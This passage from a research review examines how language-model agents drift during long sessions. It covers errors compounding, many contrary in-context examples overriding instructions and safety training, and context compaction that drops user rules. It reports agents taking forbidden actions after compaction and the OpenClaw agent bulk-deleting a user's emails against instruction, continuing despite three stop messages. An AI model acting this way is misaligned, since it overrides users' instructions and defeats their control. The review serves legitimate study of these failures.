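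The study also tested reminders. After the counter had been corrupted, stating the correct count before every message fixed it within two steps in all 20 runs. In a harder test, irrelevant text came before every message, and the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It never failed when the correct count was stated each time, whereas neutral text of the same length left 19 of 20 runs with errors. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, the counter recovered permanently in four, recovered but later failed again in four, and never recovered in five. Repeating the full rules before every step appeared to make things worse, as all eight runs on the main machine made a duplicate error within 25 steps. Stating the one fact the model needs may work better than repeating the whole instruction.

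### False claims that follow false claims

Researchers saw a similar pattern in factual answers before anyone tested it in long tasks. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with further false claims. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognized 87%, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of them.

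Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, 74% of claims that followed a true claim were false, and a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false if it followed a false one. In the largest model, these figures were 29% and 1.71. Multiplying each pair shows that about 80% of claims that followed a false claim were false in the smallest model, and about 50% in the largest. The largest model was more accurate in both situations, but its error rate rose more after a false claim (by 21 percentage points, compared with 6).

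Difficult topics could explain some of the tendency for false claims to follow earlier ones. To control for difficulty, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained. This control is weak, because an answer with one false claim in 20 and an answer with 15 both qualify. Better evidence comes from an intervention in which Chakrabarti used a stronger model to adjust the token probabilities between a false claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the false claims that would have followed. The adjustment may also have introduced some of the stronger model's knowledge, though the method was designed to limit this.

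Other behaviours also persist from one answer to the next. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) adds the probability that a behaviour recurs when the previous answer showed it to the probability that it stays absent when the previous answer didn't. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged about 1.58 for refusals and 1.12 for false answers. The sum can be near 1 even when the relative effect is large. If a model errs on 1% of answers after a correct one and 3% after an error, it is three times as likely to err after an error, but the sum is only 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02.

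These conversations put similar questions next to each other, so questions that deserved a refusal often came one after another. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the carryover diminished. They conclude that the effect depends on a coherent conversation, but shuffling would have the same result if the model mostly answered each question based on that question alone.

### When deleting the error makes things worse

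If mistakes in the context cause more mistakes, removing them should help. It does help in the running-sum task, where a wrong total exists only in the text. But an agent's mistakes also change files, bookings and databases, and the agent may need its record of those mistakes.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 planning tasks that other models had started. In each, the earlier model had saved a wrong entry, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. The new model got 50% of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the error in the saved plan, accuracy fell to 44%. When they left the error in the history and added a note identifying it and giving the correct value,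 accuracy rose to 66%. With a note of the same length that contained no useful information, accuracy was 51%.

The note's success is partly unsurprising, since it contains an answer. The drop to 44% is more informative, because the rewritten history contained the same answer. Most of the loss came from entries other than the edited one, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The agent may have seen no reason to revisit the edited entry because it looked finished. The edit removed only one error from a history of several hundred messages, so any benefit from reduced self-conditioning would have been small. The result doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, but it means that tidying an agent's history has a drawback that their task could not show.

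### Two models with no human in between

In most chats, a person regularly adds text that the model would not have written. When two copies of a model talk to each other, every message after the opening comes from the same weights, and any habit in one message can make the same habit more likely in the next.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied debates between language models, using seven models and 20 controversial topics. In each 20-turn debate, one side supported a statement and the other opposed it. The two sides were copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. Ko and Geiping converted every reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where the debates ended.

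Self-play debates started in roughly the same region, but each model's debates then moved toward a different area. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractor-like, meaning that a model's conversations tend to end up there whatever the topic. To measure each model's separation, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints. A score above 1 means that the groups are distinct, and scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping also found the pattern when neither side had a position to defend and when they repeated some debates with different random seeds.

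When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The figure ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Final replies from the same debate share a thread of argument, which would bring them closer even if neither model had changed its style. But a separate analysis suggests that style does spread between models. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than when they debated copies of themselves.

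Ko and Geiping also calculated how far each model moved toward its partner, on a scale where 0 is the model's own self-play endpoint and 1 is the partner's. Claude Haiku moved least (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano most (0.67). These scores are probably too high. If a model's self-play debate ends in an unusual place, its next debate will probably end closer to its average, and that shift can look like movement toward the partner.

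The best-known case of this kind is the "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in 2025. More than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols and very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplifies what it has just read. Ko and Geiping's results suggest that such escalation is not the general rule. When they asked models without an assigned side for their views after every turn, the answers settled at a level typical of each model and did not become steadily more extreme.

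Self-conditioning is a plausible cause of these endpoints, but the study did not test it directly. A model might reach the same endpoint because of its weights, regardless of what it said early in the debate. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could replace a few early replies with another model's and check whether the debate still ends in the same area.

### Does a model's own text have more influence?

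Text can influence a model even if the model didn't write it. Sinha and colleagues inserted artificial answers under the model's role marker, and agents in the trading simulation continued another model's drift. Most of the evidence on whether the role marker itself matters concerns how readily a model corrects an error.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. A model that was right 80% of the time when the error was in the user's message would be right only about 28% of the time when the same error was in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89.3% of the gap, so the models could correct these errors but usually didn't.

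Training seems to cause much of this. Tsui found that the examples used to train ordinary assistants hardly ever show a writer correcting a mistake, and that further training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the gap by 76%. Presenting an error as someone else's helped much less when the model had made the error itself, and models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. The test also changes the error's position as well as its role, since the model sees its own error partway through a reply and the user's error before it starts one.

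Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry and asked the model to check it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly raised how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, and the largest increase was 93 percentage points. The comparison condition had no second copy of the claim, so the repetition itself may have helped. In a follow-up with one model, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the gain to separating the claim from the surrounding text and part to the role label. Models that didn't reject the claim often still reached the right final answer.

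Both studies suggest that a model is less likely to challenge an error under its own role marker. Neither measures whether such an error leads to more later mistakes than the same error from another source. The running-sum task could test this if the model read the wrong totals in a second bookkeeper's entries instead of its own.

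## How many in-context examples outweigh an instruction

An agent's session has the same form as a prompt full of worked examples. By step 300, the context holds 300 situations, each followed by what the agent did, and nothing in the format distinguishes a record of past actions from examples to follow. If the agent deleted files without asking in 20 of those situations, the context contains 20 examples of doing so.

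*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that in-context examples can override biases from a model's original training, but only when there are many of them. Enough contrary examples may override an instruction in the same way. The number needed depends on how strongly the model favours the instruction at the start and how much each example weakens that preference.

### The power law of 2024

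Anil and colleagues (2024) gave models growing numbers of examples of a behaviour and recorded the probability p that the model would show it next. Averaged over many test questions, the results followed a power law in the number of examples n:

−ln p(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side shrinks as the behaviour becomes more likely and reaches zero when it is certain. C sets how unlikely the behaviour is after one example, α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely, and K is the part that remains however many examples are added. With C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, a typical probability is 2% after one example, 37% after 16 and 61% after 64.

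The law held for ordinary tasks and for behaviours that safety training is meant to suppress. Safety training raised C but left α almost unchanged, even when it targeted this weakness directly. In the example above, doubling C to 8 quadruples the number of examples needed for the behaviour to reach the same probability, but it can still reach it. Larger models learned faster from examples.

These models date from 2023, so the constants are only of historical interest. Newer models can be harder to influence, as Rodríguez Salgado found in tests with short records and a neutral prompt. The finding about C and α has held up better, because later work reached a similar conclusion by another method.

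### The instruction as prior odds

Bayes' rule offers an explanation for why examples add up. Suppose the model's output depends on which of two descriptions fits the session better: "this assistant follows the instruction" or "this assistant does what the examples show". The instruction sets the prior odds between them, and each example multiplies those odds by how much likelier it is under one description than under the other. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

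L(n) = L₀ − s · n

L₀ is the prior log-odds in favour of following the instruction, and each contrary example lowers the log-odds by s. After n examples, the log-odds are L = L₀ − ns, and the probability of following the instruction is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). If L₀ = 6, the prior odds are about 403 to 1. If s = 0.2, each contrary example multiplies the odds by about 0.82, and the odds are even after 6/0.2 = 30 examples.

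| Contrary examples | Log-odds for the instruction | Probability of following it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 30 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 40 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 50 | −4 | 1.8% |

The evidence grows at a constant rate, but compliance barely changes at first and then falls sharply. If this model is right, an agent that has followed its instruction through ten contrary examples may be much closer to failing than its record would lead us to expect. A stronger instruction delays the drop but does not prevent it. With L₀ = 12, the crossover comes at 60 examples.

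### Why further examples count for less

The illustration treats every example as independent evidence, which is rarely true of a session. If an agent deletes 50 temporary files in one batch, the 50 deletions reflect a single decision, and after the first few the rest are no surprise under either description. Statisticians have a formula for N measurements that are all correlated with one another to the same degree ρ. They carry as much information as

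N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 50 examples count as about 8.5, and no number of examples can ever count as more than 10. An instruction that needs 30 independent examples to overturn it would then survive indefinitely.

The power law also departs from the simple model. If each example added the same amount of evidence, as the simple model assumes, −ln p for the demonstrated behaviour would fall from 0.69 at 30 examples to 0.0025 at 60. Under a power law with α = 0.5, it would fall only to 0.49. One likely reason for the slower fall is overlap between examples. Another is averaging across prompts, since a mixture of fast and slow exponential curves can look like a power law even if each prompt follows the simple model.

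*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a Bayesian curve describes real models better than other curves, including a power law. In the Bayesian curve, each example adds k · ln(P₊/P₋) to the log-odds of the demonstrated task, where P₊ is the example's probability under that task, P₋ is its probability under the alternatives, and k measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The researchers fitted each curve to the first 5% of the examples in small models trained on artificial data, then predicted the rest. The Bayesian curve did best, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law.

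Four competing curves had average errors between 0.160 and 0.168 on seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Both the Bayesian and the purely descriptive curves fit, so a good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism.

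The constants in the Bayesian curve have a meaning. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training and found that the training had lowered the prior for unsafe behaviours, but enough in-context examples still brought them back. This matches the earlier finding that safety training changed C and not α. The pattern may not hold for heavier training, because in the small models, one method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed the model's knowledge of each task.

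### Instructions against contrary examples

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested an explicit instruction against conflicting examples, which none of the experiments above did. The first user message told the model how to answer every question in the conversation. They then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant did something else, and asked one more question. In some tests the instruction was to output a fixed text, such as "USA", but the assistant answered "EU" in the inserted turns. In others the instruction was to perform a task, such as translating into Russian, but the assistant translated into French in the inserted turns.

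The table gives the smallest number of contrary turns tested at which a model's average compliance was 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed text | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not reached by 50 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 1 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 1 | 1 |

No universal number of examples outweighs an instruction. Even a single model's crossover, the point where its compliance falls to 50%, can mislead because it averages over instructions. GPT-5.2's compliance with tasks averaged 57% over the whole range and did not fall to 50% until 43 turns. It probably stayed near one half throughout because the model followed some instructions and not others. The data on preferences support this, since the model followed instructions to express a liking for helpfulness 48 percentage points more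 often than instructions to express a dislike.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed an even larger gap with fixed texts, complying 87% of the time when the required sentence was true or fitted its trained values and 6% of the time when it was false or went against them. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds of compliance depend on training as well as on the instruction, so they are lower for an operator's rule that goes against the model's inclinations.

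Distance from the instruction is a poor explanation for these results. Translations and code take up more space than one word, so the instruction was further back in the task tests, yet models generally followed it for longer there. Still, the instruction does get further away as turns accumulate, and the test had no length-matched control with neutral turns to isolate that effect. Order may matter more. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that, when two conflicting lines were surrounded by realistic text, 25 of 26 model configurations followed the later one more than half the time. The contrary turns in Camassa and Shiller's test always come after the instruction, so for models that stopped following it after one such turn, recency could explain as much as the example itself.

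The argument about correlation doesn't easily explain the contrast between fixed texts and tasks. Fifty copies of one word would seem to carry less evidence than 50 different translations, yet they overrode the instruction sooner in most models. Camassa and Shiller added two tests on three models to investigate. When the model had to read each question but answer with one word, "science" or "humanities", the examples overrode the instruction about as easily as fixed texts did. When it had to write varied sentences unrelated to the question, it followed the instruction at least as well as it did with tasks. Variety in the output therefore seems to protect the instruction. This may be because models can copy an identical answer without inferring a rule.

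*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models still in training can copy the answer shared by all the in-context examples, even when the test question calls for a different one. On a letter-counting version of this test, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% accuracy throughout training. OLMo3-32B solved the task more often but could suddenly revert to copying.

Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's average compliance with tasks from 57% to 92%, and its compliance no longer fell to 50% within 50 turns. Hermes-4 70B's average rose from 4% to 60%, though the model sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the contrary one.

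### Examples and steering in one equation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, extended the Bayesian account to changes made inside the model. Activation steering adds a vector associated with a behaviour to the model's activations. They proposed that steering changes the prior odds of the behaviour while examples supply evidence, so that the two add up:

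log-odds of the behaviour = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, a its effect per unit, b the prior log-odds without steering, N the number of examples, and γ the weight of the evidence. With α = 0, this is the simple model. With α above 0, each example counts for less than the one before. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover:

N* = [−(a · m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

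Suppose b = −6 and γ = 0.2, as in the earlier illustration. Without steering, the crossover is at 30 examples when α = 0, about 70 when α = 0.2, and 900 when α = 0.5. A small error in α therefore makes a predicted crossover nearly useless. When α = 0.5, steering that adds 3 to the log-odds lowers the crossover from 900 examples to 225.

In the main tests, the model answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement, after seeing up to 128 example answers that fit a character such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. On Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities for steering strengths left out of the fit, and at 0.97 with the observed crossovers. Results were similar for two other small models. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the characters after a few examples.

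The correlations are impressive, but the test is easier than it sounds. Bigelow and colleagues fitted four constants separately for each model and character, and most of the steering strengths left out of the fit lay between ones that were included. They did not test whether data from short contexts predict behavior in long ones, which someone worried about drift needs to know. The equation describes averages over 100 sequences of examples, not a single session. The pattern also failed to hold under very strong steering, which pushed answers toward chance.

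The derivation assumes the power law and does not explain why later examples contribute less. If the n-th example contributes evidence A · n^(−α), the total over N examples is about A · N^(1−α)/(1−α), which gives the last term of the equation. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies an equation of the same form to models that learn the structure of a graph from context. It assumes that more complex structures start with lower prior odds, and examines whether the fitted constants suggest inference or mere copying of recent tokens.

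### How much evidence is a model's answer worth?

An ideal Bayesian observer tracks how much evidence it has, whatever form the evidence takes. The mathematical case that language models do something similar rests on special conditions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the best-known proof concerns an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes, and that it doesn't extend to arbitrary prompts. In direct tests, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

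Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured the violation with coin tosses. They gave nine open models either a record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, then showed them new tosses and measured how far the answers moved. The weight of the old evidence is

w = m · a/S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final answer still depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new one. If 16 new tosses leave a at 0.6 and S at 0.3, the old evidence is worth 32 tosses. For an ideal observer, 64 tosses are always worth 64. In the models, they were worth 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary, and models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than the small ones.

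The models treated instructions just as inconsistently. When the researchers told a model to assume a certain probability of heads and then asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, no model revised the instructed value in light of new tosses. When they asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, four of the six models they ran locally did revise it. An ideal observer would treat both questions alike. A single number such as L₀ = 6 is therefore a convenient simplification, because whether examples override an instruction can depend on the question.

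Llama-3.1-8B's answer also depended on layout. It changed when 16 new tosses were on a separate line, but not when the same tosses continued the line of the old record. Three models came close to the ideal when they reasoned before answering. They wrote out the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total, which made the old evidence worth 58 to 67. Reasoning may help Camassa and Shiller's models in a related way, by repeating the instruction in the recent text, but neither study tested this.

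Li and colleagues also qualify the idea that steering changes the prior. Bigelow and colleagues kept the steering on while the model read the evidence. Li and colleagues instead altered the activations once, at the end of a record of tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses then removed most of the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. The alteration had changed the answer, but its effect was less durable than that of real evidence.

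### Opinions after debate and reading

A model's answers can also change during a session when the context contains no examples of its behaviour and no instruction for it to drift from. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading long political texts changed 6.7% to 27.2% of stated positions across six models. Doing research, which left shorter excerpts in the context, changed 1.7% to 10.8%.

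The researchers also had models choose actions that implied a position, such as selecting a particular tool. These choices shifted too, though not always together with the stated opinions. In persuasive conversations of 2 to 10 rounds, stated opinions moved early and then levelled off, while choices kept changing. If the same accumulating evidence drove both, it must have affected opinions and choices differently.

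The debate figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because Geng and colleagues selected questions on which different models tended to disagree. They also mainly compared answers before and after the added context, without testing a neutral text of the same length, so some of the changes may be random. However, reading tended to move stated opinions toward the politics of the text, which random changes would not do.

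To see what caused the shift, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most relevant to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4's shift in this smaller test was 90% both before and after they removed 200 sentences. They conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than specific information. But the 200 sentences on their own also produced a 90% shift, so the texts may have repeated the same points many times. Also, unlike an example of rule-breaking, an argument can give a model a good reason to change its answer.

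### From uniform examples to ordinary turns

Experiments have shown that a run of examples that all violate an instruction can override it, and that the effect of examples on a model's trained defaults follows smooth curves. Applying those curves to an ordinary session is extrapolation. In Camassa and Shiller's test, every turn after the instruction violates it, whereas real sessions also include turns that follow the instruction or have nothing to do with it.

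The simple Bayesian model predicts that the mix of lapses and compliant turns matters a lot. Suppose the log-odds of following the instruction start at 6, and each lapse lowers them by 0.2 while each compliant turn raises them by 0.2. After 100 relevant turns with 10 lapses, the log-odds are 22, so the language model is more likely to follow the instruction than it was at the start. Prohibitions are more vulnerable to drift because obeying one leaves little in the text to imitate. If each compliant turn adds only 0.02, the same session leaves the log-odds at 5.8, and 40 lapses in 100 turns would lower them to −0.8. Drift therefore requires a steady supply of contrary turns, which can come from users, documents or the language model's own errors, as in the running-sum experiment. The trading agents copied random strings, which suggests that these turns don't have to make sense.

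Many turns are also ambiguous. An agent that deletes a file after the user has mentioned it might be acting on permission or ignoring the rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with the same number of examples that fit only one. Models learned less from the ambiguous examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. Turns from real work should therefore influence a model less than turns that a researcher wrote to demonstrate a pattern.

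Evidence from longer sessions doesn't fit steady accumulation well either. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), the group of options that an agent could rely on changed partway through. Two open models settled into a routine within the first few turns after the change and rarely altered it later. This looks more like early commitment than a gradual build-up that changes behavior after 30 examples, although an agent that copies its own first choices would also show this pattern.

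Drift may also level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on two kinds of task. The models rewrote text under fixed constraints while the user made increasingly contrary requests, and they played customers with a set goal in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, the researchers measured how far each model's token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's. The difference fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing. Reminders of the goal lowered the estimated level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

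Dongre and colleagues infer a restoring force because the difference between the tested model and GPT-4.1 tended to shrink after it had been large. Random fluctuation around a constant level would give the same result, so the data are better evidence of stability than of a restoring force. Both models also read the same conversation, so if the contrary requests moved them in the same direction, the difference would stay flat while both drifted. The rewriting sessions lasted only eight turns, too few to rule out a later collapse of the kind the Bayesian model predicts.

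## What is lost when an agent's context is summarized

In nearly all the experiments so far, the opening instruction stayed in the context, so a model that drifted could still read it. Compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary, can remove that instruction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the model can't recover it by paying more attention to its context, and the agent may have no sign that anything is missing.

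### How an agent compacts its context

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most popular agents share:

1. The context starts with the system prompt and descriptions of the available tools. The agent's software adds the user's message.
2. If the context is too long, the software compacts it.
3. The model reads the context and writes a response, which may include tool calls such as a command to run.
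4. The software runs the calls, adds the response and the results to the context, and returns to step 2. If there are no calls, it shows the response to the user and waits.

One user message can set off dozens of rounds, so compaction often happens in the middle of a task, when nobody is watching.

Agents usually summarize, or compact, their context when it reaches a set number of tokens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window. Some developers compact much earlier, because long contexts lower accuracy. *Slipstream* (Chen and colleagues) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

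Claude Code and OpenCode, two coding agents, can first shorten the results of old tool calls without changing the messages. The main step is usually self-summarization, in which the model doing the task receives the whole history with a fixed request to summarize it. These summaries are very short. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models summarize histories of 100,000 tokens. The average summary was between about 350 and 860 tokens long, depending on the model, the prompt and the material. Histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of nearly the same length, so a longer history leaves less room in the summary for any given rule.

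When agent software summarizes the context, it usually keeps the system prompt word for word. OpenCode, for example, starts the new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. A rule from the user's first message, or from a document that the agent read, stays in the context only if the summary repeats it. Files on disk don't change. Many agents also store the full transcript, but the model no longer reads it. An agent could avoid summarizing earlier summaries by summarizing the original history again for every query, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that with a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, each query would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5.

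### A summary written before the question

Tirmazi and colleagues treat the choice of what to keep as a mathematical problem with two players. Alice, who represents the model as it writes the summary, holds the history. Bob, who represents the model that later reads the summary, will receive a question about that history. Alice sends Bob one message of limited length without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer from that message alone.

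Computer scientists call this one-way communication. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary that keeps the error rate at or below ε is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so in the communication problem. Known limits on how short a message can be therefore also apply to summaries, however capable the model that writes them.

One such limit concerns a history with N independent yes-or-no facts, any one of which might come up later. The message then needs at least

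(1 − H(ε)) · N bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

Storing 10,000 facts with a 10% error rate takes about 5,300 bits, which saves less than half the space needed to store them without errors. Real sessions are easier to summarize because many details are predictable and most never matter again, but the summarizer has to choose what to keep before it is clear which details will matter.

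Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a compaction service that Anthropic offers to developers. They put 15,000 items in the context and told the service that every later question would be whether a given item was among them. The error rate on those questions was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this purpose, made far fewer errors using the same amount of space. A list of arbitrary items is about the worst case for a prose summary, so the result is weak evidence of how well compaction works on ordinary tasks.

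Later compactions work from the earlier summary, so they can only discard more of the original conversation. A lost detail can return only from outside, for instance when the agent rereads a file or the user repeats an instruction. If a rule has an independent 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten (0.95¹⁰) and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. The chances are probably not independent, though, because once a summary lists a rule under a heading such as "Constraints", the next summary may copy the list. If the only real risk were at the first compaction, the rule would still have a 95% chance of surviving all ten.

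### Obedience before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break rules that compaction has removed. Each of nine tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does routine work until the software compacts the history, and then a user asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action, such as an email to an outside address. Chen ran each task three times per model and condition, so each single-model figure in the table comes from 27 runs.

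| Model | Violations with no rule | Rule in full context | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Without any rule (first column), the models took the forbidden action in about half the runs, so the 30% in the last column means that compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action more often after compaction than with no rule. Chen suggests that its summaries made the pending task look routine, but with 27 runs per figure, the difference could be due to chance.

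A closer check of 81 compacted runs used a majority vote of three language models to judge whether each summary still contained the rule. None of the 18 runs that kept the rule ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the 63 runs that lost it.

Something else in the summary could still explain the violations, so Chen also edited summaries directly, using GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to the same summary returned the rate to 0%. This is the cleanest causal evidence in the study because the two summaries differ only in the rule.

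GLM-5.1's perfect score in the table therefore came from its summaries. It broke the rule in 53% of runs when it continued from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when it continued from its own. The agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, violations ranged from 33% when Claude was the agent to 93% when DeepSeek was, so Chen slightly overstates the result in concluding that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. The software matters too, since GLM-5.1's violation rate reached 70% with a summarizer from LangMem, a widely used library.

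The effect of compaction depends heavily on where the rule appears. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software preserved. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when a user had stated the same rule, by 45 when the rule was in the agent's memory and by 33 when a tool had returned it.

The effect of compaction also depends on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 points for five company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for four safety norms, such as not revealing personal data. Models mostly refuse to break those safety norms because of their training, so compaction mainly affects rules that appear only in the context.

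Chen's summaries were deliberately short. In a separate test, 88% of rules survived when summaries were limited to 300 words, and violations occurred in 7% of runs. With a 15-word limit, 23% of rules survived and violations occurred in 28% of runs. Few developers would summarize a working session in 15 words, so the headline figure describes harsh compaction. But the histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and the main test compacted each one only once. With four rounds of compaction, violations reached 78%.

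### An inbox cleared without permission

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. During compaction, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It began deleting emails in bulk.

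The explanation is Yue's own, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. She had some doubts about it. Before the incident she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she thought she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she sent three new messages telling it to stop. She had to run to the computer to end the session.

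Wang and colleagues reproduced the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and the summary prompt that OpenClaw uses. The agent was instructed to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

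Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds and five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they are probably not fully independent. The experiment also had no equally long runs without compaction, so it can't show whether the agent would eventually have started deleting anyway. Still, it makes Yue's explanation plausible.

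Repeating the instruction right after compaction, with the same summary and inbox, lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 suggest that the missing rule was not the only problem. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which conflicted with the rule.

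### Constraints in long histories

Wang and colleagues started from the inbox test and ran a larger study of side constraints, their term for instructions about how to do a task that stay in force for the rest of the session. They inserted 15 such constraints into long histories of chats, tool use and web research, compacted the histories in several ways, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each constraint was still there. On average, 17% survived, or about 23% if we exclude two methods that write no summary and kept almost none.

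Many of the histories joined separate sessions, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. Each chat history combined about 128 conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. GPT-5.4-mini, given a prompt with a section for constraints, kept 98% of the constraints in web research and under 7% in chats. But the methods also lost most of the constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, keeping at most 28.6% of those that users had written into reports of software problems.

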